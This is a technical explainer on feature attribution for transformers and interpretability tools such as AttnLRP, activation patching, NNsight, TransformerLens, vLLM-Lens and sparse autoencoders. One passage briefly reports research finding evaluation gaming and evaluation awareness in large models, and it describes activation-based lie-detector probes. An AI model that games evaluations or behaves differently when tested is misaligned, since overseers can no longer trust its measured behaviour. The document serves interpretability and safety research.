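Suppose three tokens have attention scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the baseline and 2.001, 1 and 2 for the actual input. The first token's weight falls from 0.67 to 0.42, almost entirely because the third token's score has risen. The position-by-position rule divides this fall of 0.24 by the first score's own change of 0.001, which gives a multiplier of about −240 and attributes the entire fall to the first score. The contributions still add up to the correct total. The layer in the DNA test also uses softmax, so its tiny error shows that the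 total is right, but not that the rule divided it correctly among the 1,000 logits.

When a network ends in a softmax, Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the logits instead of the softmax output, so that credit doesn't have to pass through the softmax. This workaround can't be used inside attention, because every attention layer has a softmax that credit must pass through to reach the queries and keys.

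Layer normalisation causes the opposite problem from multiplication. It divides a vector by its own spread, so doubling the vector leaves the result practically unchanged. Take the vector (1, −1), whose normalised form is also about (1, −1). Compared with a baseline of zeros, the first output has risen by 1. But the gradients multiplied by the inputs add up to only

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma^2+\epsilon}\approx 0.000001$$

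if the small constant $\epsilon$ is $10^{-6}$. An ordinary gradient therefore doubles the credit at a multiplication and loses nearly all of it at a normalisation layer. The exact errors depend on the baseline, but a transformer has both operations in every layer, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids rules for individual layers by using ordinary gradients at many points between the baseline and the input. Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). With $x'$ as the baseline, the score for feature $i$ is

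$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For $y=ab$, the gradient for $a$ rises from 0 to 1 along the path, so its average is 1/2. Each input gets 1/2, and the total is correct. As *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains, the scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$ if the network is differentiable everywhere.

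The method also has implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) notes that DeepLIFT and LRP don't address this property. Implementation invariance keeps irrelevant details of how someone wrote the network from affecting the scores. But it also means that integrated gradients, like model-agnostic methods, can't tell calculation from recall in the earlier addition example. The original paper acknowledges that it doesn't address interactions between features or the network's logic.

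Software has to approximate the integral with a finite number of steps. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps are enough to come within 5% of the integral. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass, and a backward pass that only needs gradients for the inputs takes about as much compute as a forward pass. An explanation therefore takes about as much compute as 40 to 600 forward passes, compared with 4,048 for Kernel SHAP's default on a 1,000-token prompt. The backward passes also need the activations from the forward pass, so the software has to keep them in memory or recalculate them.

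For text, the integrated gradients path runs between embeddings, and most points on it don't correspond to any token. A baseline of zeros can also make the integral very hard to approximate. If we multiply a vector by $\alpha$ and normalise it, the result jumps from zero to nearly its final value while $\alpha$ is still tiny. For a single normalisation layer with $\sigma^2=1$ and $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, 20 evenly spaced steps capture about 0.05% of the change, and 300 steps capture about 10%. Embeddings with smaller entries make the jump more gradual, and a whole transformer has other routes around the normalisation. Using another token's embedding as the baseline usually keeps the path away from zero. The user can check the approximation by comparing the sum of the scores with the change in the output, as with DeepLIFT.

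### Rules made for attention

The other solution is to write better rules. Like DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes credit, called relevance, from the output back through the network. Each input to a weighted sum gets relevance in proportion to its term in the sum. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) added rules for the parts of a transformer that this rule doesn't cover.

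When a transformer multiplies two activations, AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each. This split is the Shapley value with a baseline of zero, and Achtibat and colleagues prove that without the division by two, the total relevance doubles. For layer normalisation, AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant and passes the relevance through unchanged. This preserves the total but assigns an entry no relevance for its effect on the divisor.

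Softmax is more difficult. If $x_i$ is a token's attention score, $s_i$ is its weight and $R_i$ is the relevance that has reached that weight, the score receives

$$x_i\Big(R_i-s_i\sum_jR_j\Big)$$

If the softmax scores are 2, 1 and 0 and the first weight has one unit of relevance, the scores receive relevance of 0.67, −0.24 and 0. The second value is negative because raising the second score would lower the first weight. The remaining 0.57 goes to a constant. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by pointing out that softmax returns positive weights even when every score is zero.

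Earlier versions of LRP distributed all of the relevance among the scores, which can lead to division by numbers close to zero. In one example with Llama 2, two such versions produced relevances as large as $10^{15}$, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4. CP-LRP, an earlier method by Ameen Ali and colleagues, avoids the problem by treating the attention weights as constants. It can show which tokens' values the model used, but it assigns no relevance to the queries and keys that directed attention to those tokens.

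Achtibat and colleagues tested the methods by replacing tokens' embeddings with zeros, once from the most relevant token to the least and once in the opposite order. A good explanation should produce a large gap between the two curves of the model's output. The first two columns below give the size of this gap for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The last two give how often the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer in a passage:

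| Method | Movie reviews | Next word on Wikipedia | Answers, Mixtral 8x7b | Answers, Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3% | 3% |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% | 60% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% | 10% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% | 94% |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% | 91% |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% | 94% |

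AttnLRP came first or tied for first on all four, though its lead over gradient-weighted attention, which combines attention weights from all the layers, was sometimes small. Integrated gradients used only 20 steps, so it might have done better with more. The zero embeddings in the test may also favor AttnLRP, which uses zero as the reference for several of its rules. The comparison didn't include DeepLIFT or Deep SHAP, so it doesn't show how far they fall short on the same models. Kernel SHAP took too much computation to run on the language models, but on an image transformer it scored 4.71, compared with 6.19 for AttnLRP.

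Achtibat and colleagues tested the role of individual rules on Mixtral, a model that sends each token through a few of its many feed-forward networks. They started with CP-LRP, which found the answer 50% of the time, and replaced its rules one kind of layer at a time. The new attention rules raised this to 70%, the rule for products in the feed-forward networks to 78%, and the rule for choosing between those networks to 96%. A new model design can therefore make an explainer less accurate until someone writes the missing rule.

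### What AttnLRP costs

AttnLRP needs one forward and one backward pass, plus a second forward pass if the software saves memory by recalculating some activations. Memory is a bigger obstacle than the number of passes. Achtibat and colleagues couldn't use AttnLRP to explain a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its full context of 4,096 tokens on four GPUs with 40 GB each, even with recalculation. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up 140 of the 160 GB. Methods that only change the input fit in memory but needed far more passes.

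The LXT software is free to download, but companies should check the licence first, because the documentation lists the permissive BSD-3 licence but also describes LRP as a patented technology that is free only for personal and scientific use.

AttnLRP passes relevance through every layer, so it also scores individual neurons. In Phi-1.5, a small language model, Achtibat and colleagues found a neuron that was most active on texts about cold weather and had high relevance for the answer "Arctic" after "The ice bear lives in the". When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model said that ice bears live in a candy store. This shows that the sweets neuron can steer the model's output, but because they changed both neurons at once, it is weaker evidence that the cold-weather neuron was responsible for "Arctic".

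AttnLRP also lacks implementation invariance. Suppose a network multiplies three activations that all equal 1. If it calculates $(ab)c$, its multiplication rule gives 1/2 of the relevance to $c$ and 1/4 each to $a$ and $b$. If it calculates $a(bc)$, $a$ gets 1/2, and $b$ and $c$ get 1/4 each. The output is the same in both cases, and so are the Shapley values, at 1/3 each. The softmax rule has a similar weakness. Adding 5 to all three scores in the earlier example leaves every attention weight unchanged, but the relevances change from 0.67, −0.24 and 0 to 2.34, −1.47 and −0.45.

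### Recent extensions

Results labelled "LRP" aren't always comparable, because the implementations differ. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions for transformers used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, not the feed-forward ones. More recent work still makes some of AttnLRP's choices. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) rejects passing relevance unchanged through softmax, because every softmax output depends on every input. It does pass relevance unchanged through normalisation layers, and describes this as an approximation.

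*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which finds the operations that need a rule by using PyTorch's record of the calculations instead of a table of layers. PyTorch stores this record as a graph so that it can compute gradients later. DynamicLRP goes backwards through the graph and applies a rule at each step. It should therefore find a multiplication that the model's code performs outside any named layer, though someone still has to write the rule for multiplication.

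The same rules can score other parts of a model. *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) extends AttnLRP's rule for products to divide relevance between a layer's inputs and its learned parameters, which could help developers train a model on new tasks without overwriting the parameters that matter for old ones. *RelP* (2025) uses LRP to look for circuits, which are small groups of components that carry out a task. Researchers often look for circuits with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if they replaced an activation. RelP replaces those gradients with LRP's rules, and the paper reports more faithful results with a similar amount of computation.

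## What must a tool expose to study a transformer from the inside?

AttnLRP can score a single neuron in the middle of a network, but testing whether that neuron matters requires changing its activation and running the rest of the model. LIME and Kernel SHAP never do this, so their interfaces don't support it. A tool for studying a transformer from the inside must let users change internal activations and see how the output changes.

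### One prompt, two questions

Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". Replacing "France" with "Italy" changes the answer, so an attribution method will probably give "France" a high score. That score is correct, but it would be the same whether the model computes the capital at the word "France" or only at the last word, "is".

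Activation patching helps to find out where in the network this happens. The researcher runs the France prompt and stores the vector at every position after every layer. They then run the Italy prompt, replace one of its vectors with the stored vector from the same layer and position, and let the remaining layers run. If $m$ is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the effect of replacing the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ is

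$$r(\ell,t)=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{Italy}}}{m_{\text{France}}-m_{\text{Italy}}}$$

This is 0 if the replacement does nothing and 1 if it moves the output all the way from the Italy result to the France result.

If every word is one token, the two prompts differ only at the fourth position. In a model that generates text, each position uses only itself and earlier positions, so the first three hold the same vectors in both runs and replacing them has no effect. That leaves the country and "is". In this table for a 12-layer model, the first and last rows follow from the model's design, and the rows between them are made up:

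| Vector replaced after | At the country | At "is" |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 100% | 0% |
| Layer 4 | 97% | 4% |
| Layer 8 | 60% | 35% |
| Layer 10 | 8% | 93% |
| Layer 12 | 0% | 100% |

Before the first layer, the prompts differ only in the country's vector. The model predicts the next word using only the last layer's vector at "is", so attention has to carry the information about the country to that position. In this example, it does so mostly between layers 8 and 10. The researcher could then patch individual attention heads in those layers to find the ones responsible.

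Replacing the vector after layer 4 is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt, so the 97% there doesn't show that the vector already contains "Paris". To learn more about what a vector contains, the researcher can copy it into a different question. For example, they could copy the vector at "is" after layer 10 of the France prompt into "The language of Italy is". If the model answers "French", the vector probably carried the country, and later layers still had to work out the answer. If it answers "Paris", the vector carried either the city or both the country and the request for its capital.

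Patching has a version of the baseline problem, since the result depends on the second prompt. Comparing France with Italy can't reveal a component that detects questions about capitals, because that component does the same thing in both runs, but comparing "capital" with "language" might. Patching also combines one prompt's vector with another prompt's context, which may produce a state the model never reaches on real text.

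### What the experiment needs

A prediction function is not enough for this kind of work. The tool has to provide several other things:

- Every activation needs a name, so that the researcher can ask for the output of layer 8 at the last position.
- The tool must let the user replace an activation during a forward pass and then run the remaining layers on the new value.
- It has to store activations from one run for use in another. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so storing the residual stream for a 1,000-token prompt takes about 260 MB at two bytes per number.
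- It should calculate gradients with respect to any activation, because patching every layer and position of that prompt separately would take 32,000 runs.
- Some methods learn from the activations of a large collection of texts. The vectors from a single layer take up about 8 TB for a billion tokens.
- All of this has to work when the model is too large for one GPU or one machine.

Gradients reduce the 32,000 runs to two forward passes and one backward pass. Attribution patching, the method that RelP modifies, estimates the effect of each replacement as

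$$m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{Italy}}\approx(a_{\text{France}}-a_{\text{Italy}})\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

where $a$ is the activation and the gradient comes from the Italy run. The estimate assumes that the output changes in a straight line between the two values, so researchers usually check the most promising activations with real patches.

### PyTorch hooks

PyTorch itself can supply most of this through hooks. A hook is a function that the user attaches to part of a network. PyTorch calls it whenever that part runs and passes it the inputs or outputs, which the function can save or replace.

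*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using Llama 3.1 8B and the prompt "The truth is the". A hook sets three neurons in one feed-forward layer to 10 at the last position, which reverses the meaning of the model's answer, for example from "truth" to "lie". The intervention takes six lines of code, the last of which removes the hook so that it doesn't change the model's later answers too.

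The six lines are easy to write, but they may not work on another model. GPT-2's layers are at `model.transformer.h`, while Llama's are at `model.model.layers`. These names come from Hugging Face's Transformers library, the usual source of open models, where each architecture has its own naming conventions.

The conventions can also change. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, reports that version 4.54 of the library caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Layers in Llama and Qwen models had returned a tuple, a kind of list, with the activations as its first item, but in the new version they returned the activations directly. Code that took the first item would then get the activations for only the first text in the batch, and could run without an error.

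### TransformerLens

TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, originally solved the naming problem by rebuilding every model in the library's own code. This shared implementation let researchers run an experiment written for GPT-2 on Llama with few changes. One function runs the model and returns its output and a cache of named activations, and another runs it with hooks attached.

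The disadvantage was that someone had to rebuild each new architecture, and a rebuilt model could differ from the original. Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to small differences. Mixtral scores eight feed-forward networks for each token and uses the two with the highest scores. If the second and third scores are almost equal, a rounding difference can change which network runs. According to TransformerLens' *Special Cases*, the absolute errors in Mixtral's logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002 at half precision. An error of that size in one logit changes a probability by at most 0.05 percentage points, so it would rarely change an answer, but a mistake in the rebuilt code could cause much larger errors.

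TransformerLens also changed the model's parameters by default. For example, it merged the learned scale of each normalisation layer into the next matrix and subtracted the mean from what each layer adds to the residual stream. These changes make some analyses easier and leave the predictions essentially the same, but the activations no longer match the original model's. A method trained on activations from one version may therefore give wrong results on the other.

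Version 3.0 of TransformerLens, released on April 17, 2026, keeps the Hugging Face model and adds uniform names and hooks around it. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) calls the difficulty of adding models the biggest problem with the earlier design. Version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families at release, while 3.0 supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. Version 3.0 also leaves the parameters unchanged unless the user asks for the old processing. The old design still works, but the next major version will remove it.

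At launch, the new design could not load a model across several GPUs, although the old one had an option for this. The TransformerLens migration guide describes the right approach as still unsettled. The *transformer-lens* entry in the package index depscope lists a later version, 3.1.0.

### NNsight and shared models

NNsight also works on the original model, but the user writes an experiment as ordinary Python inside a block. The intervention on "The truth is the" takes three lines, and the user doesn't have to attach or remove hooks.

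In its original design, NNsight first converted this code into an intervention graph, a record of which activations to read, what to calculate from them and where to put the results. It then combined this graph with the model's own calculations and ran them together. The combined graph can't contain a loop. For example, layer 20 depends on layer 10, so a user can't change layer 10 based on the output of layer 20 in the same run.

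The graph lets a researcher write an experiment on one computer and run the model on another. NNsight can save the graph as a small file and send it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service with funding from the US National Science Foundation. NDIF keeps large models loaded and lets several researchers share a copy, while each intervention affects only the run of the person who requested it. The user adds `remote=True` to the code and gets back only the values they chose to save.

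Editing activations where the model runs can save a lot of data transfer. NDIF does this, whereas Petals, an earlier system for sharing large models, sends activations to the user's computer for editing and then back to the network. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, NDIF was much faster than Petals at patching and about as fast at ordinary predictions. NDIF also patched models with at least 3 billion parameters faster than NNsight did on the researchers' own cluster, but communication made it slower for smaller models.

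On a single machine, the choice of library had little effect on patching speed. Patching a batch of 32 sentences in Llama 3.1 8B took 0.33 to 0.35 seconds with NNsight, TransformerLens, pyvene or the older library baukit. Loading the model took about 21 seconds with TransformerLens and six seconds or less with the others, but these times were measured before TransformerLens stopped rebuilding models.

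In version 0.8.4 of nnsight, from November 2026, the user writes the steps in the order the model runs them. The library can read and change activations at each generation step, calculate gradients for internal values, and run several prompts together while keeping their activations separate. Patching France into Italy therefore takes only one block of code, which reads a vector from the France prompt and assigns it to the Italy prompt.

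### pyvene and nnterp

pyvene, which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues released in 2024, takes a different approach. The user writes a configuration that specifies the layer, the component and the kind of change, and pyvene attaches the necessary hooks. This is convenient for experiments that repeat the same kind of intervention in many places. Users can also run pyvene on top of NNsight.

nnterp adds uniform names to NNsight. With nnterp, `model.layers_output[5]` refers to the output of the sixth layer in GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and other models, whether the original code returns a tuple or not. It also has built-in functions for common experiments. One of these is the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the vector from an earlier layer to see which word it would predict at that point. In the capital example, this could show the layer at which "Paris" becomes the most likely answer.

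When someone loads a model, nnterp checks that the activations have the expected shapes, that attention weights sum to one, and that an intervention changes the output. Dumas says these checks caught the change in version 4.54 on the first day. But the checks are basic, and a tool can pass them while reading the wrong activation if it has the right shape. The range of models nnterp covers is also a little unclear, since the paper gives 16 architecture families in one place and 21 in another.

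Attention weights are particularly hard to expose because fast implementations of attention calculate the weighted averages without ever storing the full set of weights. nnterp has to switch to a slower implementation that stores them, and this didn't yet work for four of the model classes in the paper. nnterp also didn't yet give access to queries, keys and values, though this was planned.

### From small models to a trillion parameters

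When NNsight came out, interpretability research was far behind the largest models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues recorded the largest open model studied in each of 184 papers. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing gets 25%. Better open models were available for some of this period, so the researchers suggest that computing and engineering problems were part of the reason.

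At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone of a model with 530 billion parameters take up about 1 TB of GPU memory, which requires 14 GPUs with 80 GB each. Researchers then have to experiment on a model split across several machines, and there may be no single GPU that holds the whole layer they want to change.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Small models have improved so much that Llama 3.1 8B, which researchers can run on one GPU, scores well above 40% on MMLU. Some researchers also study far larger models. *vLLM-Lens* cites 2026 work by Read and colleagues that found evaluation gaming in GLM-5, which has about 750 billion parameters, and evaluation awareness (signs that a model recognises a test) in Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. They did not find the same behaviour in smaller models. These are individual studies, though, and the sources here include no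 newer survey of the model sizes that papers typically use.

vLLM-Lens itself is a tool for this kind of research, available from a UK government GitHub account. It adds access to activations to vLLM, a popular program for running language models quickly. To test it, the developers applied three lie detectors to 371 examples. Each detector is a probe, which is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. The test took four minutes and 26 seconds with Kimi K2.5 on four machines, each with four GPUs, and just under two minutes with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on two GPUs.

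In a second test, a 30-billion-parameter model generated 1,000 answers while each tool saved the activations from one layer. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as plain Hugging Face code, 10.6 times as fast as NNsight's own vLLM version and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. The developers had optimised vLLM-Lens on the same cluster, so the results may overstate its advantage. They found that a planned NNsight update would match vLLM-Lens's speed on one GPU but would still be 1.9 times slower on four.

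vLLM-Lens is fast but less flexible. It reads and changes only the residual stream, so it can run the patches in the France example but can't identify which attention head moved the information. Its developers recommend NNsight or TransformerLens for experiments it doesn't support.

None of these tools gives outside researchers access to a company's closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that companies could offer a service like NDIF without releasing their models' parameters. Anthropic already had an internal system called Garcon for inspecting and changing its own models.

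### Features that a model has learned

Patching can find an important vector, but a vector of 4,096 numbers is hard to interpret. People chose what each column in the loan data means, but a single entry in a transformer's vector often responds to several unrelated things. This happens because a network can represent more properties in a vector than the vector has entries, if few of those properties occur together.

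For example, a vector with only two entries can represent three properties as three directions, spaced evenly around a circle:

$$d_1=(1,\,0),\qquad d_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad d_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

If the second property has a strength of 2, the vector is about (−1, 1.73). Neither number means much by itself, but the vector they form points in the direction of $d_2$.

A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions automatically. It is a small network that turns an activation $x$ into a longer list of learned features $z$ and then uses them to reconstruct the activation:

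$$z=\max(0,\,W_ex+b_e),\qquad \hat{x}=W_dz+b_d$$

Here $W_e$, $W_d$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

where $\lambda$ controls the penalty for using many features at once. Some versions have no penalty and simply keep the $k$ largest values. These features are not the input variables that LIME and SHAP call features. Nobody chooses them in advance, and a person or another language model has to work out afterwards what each one means.

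Suppose the autoencoder has found the three directions, uses them in both matrices and adds no constants. For the vector (−1, 1.73), it takes the dot product with each direction and gets −1, 2 and −1. Setting the negative values to zero leaves 0, 2 and 0, which are the correct strengths. But if the first two properties are present together, each with a strength of 2, the same steps give 1, 1 and 0, and the autoencoder reconstructs only half of the vector. The method depends on properties rarely occurring together, and when they do, it can lose information that the model uses.

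Researchers can also intervene on a learned feature. To change feature $i$ from $z_i$ to $z_i'$, they add $(z_i'-z_i)$ times that feature's direction to the original activation and run the remaining layers. This preserves the part of the activation that the autoencoder couldn't reconstruct. For example, if a feature seems to represent France, setting it to zero should make the model less likely to predict "Paris".

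SAELens is a library for training and analysing sparse autoencoders. It integrates closely with TransformerLens, but according to the SAELens documentation, its autoencoders are standard PyTorch modules. A user can therefore collect activations with NNsight or ordinary hooks and pass them to an autoencoder, as long as the activations come from the layer it was trained on. Depscope's *sae-lens* page lists version 6.43.0.

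Training an autoencoder takes a large collection of activations. Saving them can take up terabytes, but recalculating them for each run makes it slower to try different settings. Many researchers therefore use autoencoders that others have trained. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released one for layer 19 of an 8-billion-parameter model and one for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. The larger model has 80 layers, so anyone who finds an important vector in another layer needs a different autoencoder.

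### Interpreto's two modules

Interpreto, a library for Hugging Face text models, has one module for attribution and another for learned features, which Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) call "concepts" in *Interpreto*. The library comes mainly from French research institutes, and its developers include people who worked on Xplique and Inseq.

The attribution module offers ten methods. Kernel SHAP, LIME, Occlusion and Sobol change the input, while the other six, including integrated gradients, use derivatives. The module scores whole words by default, but users can choose tokens or sentences. In one example, a classifier labels "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!" as joy, and LIME attributes the label mostly to "thrilled". For generated text, the user supplies the answer and clicks on a word in it to see which earlier words mattered. Users can check the scores with insertion and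 deletion tests.

The concept module has four steps:

1. It splits the model at a chosen layer, using NNsight, and collects activations from a set of texts.
2. It looks for patterns in these activations. Users can choose among 15 options, including sparse autoencoders, individual neurons and older techniques such as k-means clustering and principal component analysis.
3. It describes each concept with the words or texts that activate it most, or asks a language model to write a label.
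4. It estimates how much each concept contributes to the output.

Several of the older techniques are forms of matrix factorisation. If $A$ contains one row of activations for each token, they look for two smaller matrices with

$$A\approx CD$$

Each row of $D$ is a concept's direction, and $C$ gives each concept's strength for each token. One version, semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, requires the strengths in $C$ to be zero or more but lets the directions have negative entries. A sparse autoencoder has the same form, with $z$ as a row of $C$, but it usually has many more concepts and learns a formula to calculate their strengths.

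Interpreto therefore reuses much earlier work. It still scores words with LIME and Kernel SHAP, and it uses matrix factorisation, which is much older than transformers. The fourth step is also a kind of attribution, since it uses gradients to score concepts instead of words. The older tabular toolkits couldn't apply such methods to a transformer's activations because they had no way to collect them.

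Poché and colleagues say that attributions typically need 10 to 100 forward passes or 5 to 20 gradient calculations, which take seconds. Those counts are enough for the short sentences in their examples, but 100 passes would be far too few for Kernel SHAP on a long prompt. Small concept analyses take minutes, and large sparse autoencoders can take hours.

One of the small analyses extracts 20 concepts from Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million parameters, using 100 news articles. It takes less than three minutes on a gaming graphics card with 10 GB of memory. GPT-4.1-nano then writes the labels, and the first ten include "Entity Names", "Named Entity Indicators", "Entity References" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities". A reader can't tell how these concepts differ. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that labels can be too vague or too specific, depending on the labelling model's instructions.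 They add that a concept may be unclear because of the model, the concept method or the label, and that there is no reliable way to tell which.

In a hypothetical example meant to show how the modules complement each other, a developer's emotion classifier keeps making mistakes. Kernel SHAP highlights sensible words but doesn't reveal the cause. The concept module's results suggest that the model doesn't separate "fear" from "sadness" well, and the developer then discovers that two data sources number the emotions differently. The bug is realistic, but the developer would probably have found it faster with a simple table of predicted and correct labels than with either module.

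### What Interpreto's comparisons leave out

Poché and colleagues include two comparison tables. The one for attribution covers five libraries:

| Library | Classification | Generation | Faithfulness tests | Interactive display for generated text | Choice of token, word or sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreto | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Captum | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ferret | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
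| Inseq | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| SHAP | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The last column understates what Captum, Inseq and SHAP can do, since they can also score units larger than a token. Interpreto just has a simpler setting for this.

The other table compares libraries for finding concepts. Four of its six columns correspond to the steps of Interpreto's own pipeline, one is for metrics, and one is for documentation and easy installation. Interpreto has a tick in every column. NNsight, nnterp and TransformerLens share a row, with ticks only for splitting the model and for documentation and installation. SAELens has ticks for learning concepts, for metrics, and for documentation and installation.

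The table shows which packages a researcher would otherwise have to combine. But it has no column for changing an activation and running the rest of the model, which is one of the main reasons to use NNsight or TransformerLens. IBM's and Salesforce's tables also lacked this column, but here its absence means readers can't tell from the table that Interpreto doesn't offer the feature. Poché and colleagues don't plan to add circuit-level methods, so someone who wants to know how "France" leads to "Paris" would have to use NNsight directly.

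They do advise users to check explanations with other tests, including ablations, which remove part of a model or its input. Testing a concept requires intervening on it, because a label such as "Entity Names" describes the texts that activate the concept, not its effect on the output.

### Unstable features and simple baselines

The features an autoencoder learns also depend on the training run. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. The autoencoders had about 131,000 features each and shared only around 30% of them. A feature can be useful even if another run doesn't find it, but one autoencoder's features aren't a complete list of what the model represents.

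*AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. It measured how well each method could detect a concept in a text and steer the model towards writing about that concept. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task, which makes the resources they require harder to justify. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering. One of the best detection methods was to subtract the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

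The comparison favors the simpler methods in one respect. They start with a concept that someone has named, and the subtraction also needs labelled examples of it, while a sparse autoencoder finds its features without a named concept or labelled examples. A researcher who already knows what to look for should probably try the subtraction first. Someone looking for a problem that nobody has thought of can't do that, and AxBench doesn't measure how well autoencoders find such problems.

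The poor steering may also have come partly from choosing the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov distinguish features that respond to a concept in the input from features that make the model write about it. They found that few features do both well. When they left out features with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that use labelled examples. A feature that activates whenever a text mentions France may therefore do little to make the model answer "Paris". To find out, a researcher has to change the feature and run the model.
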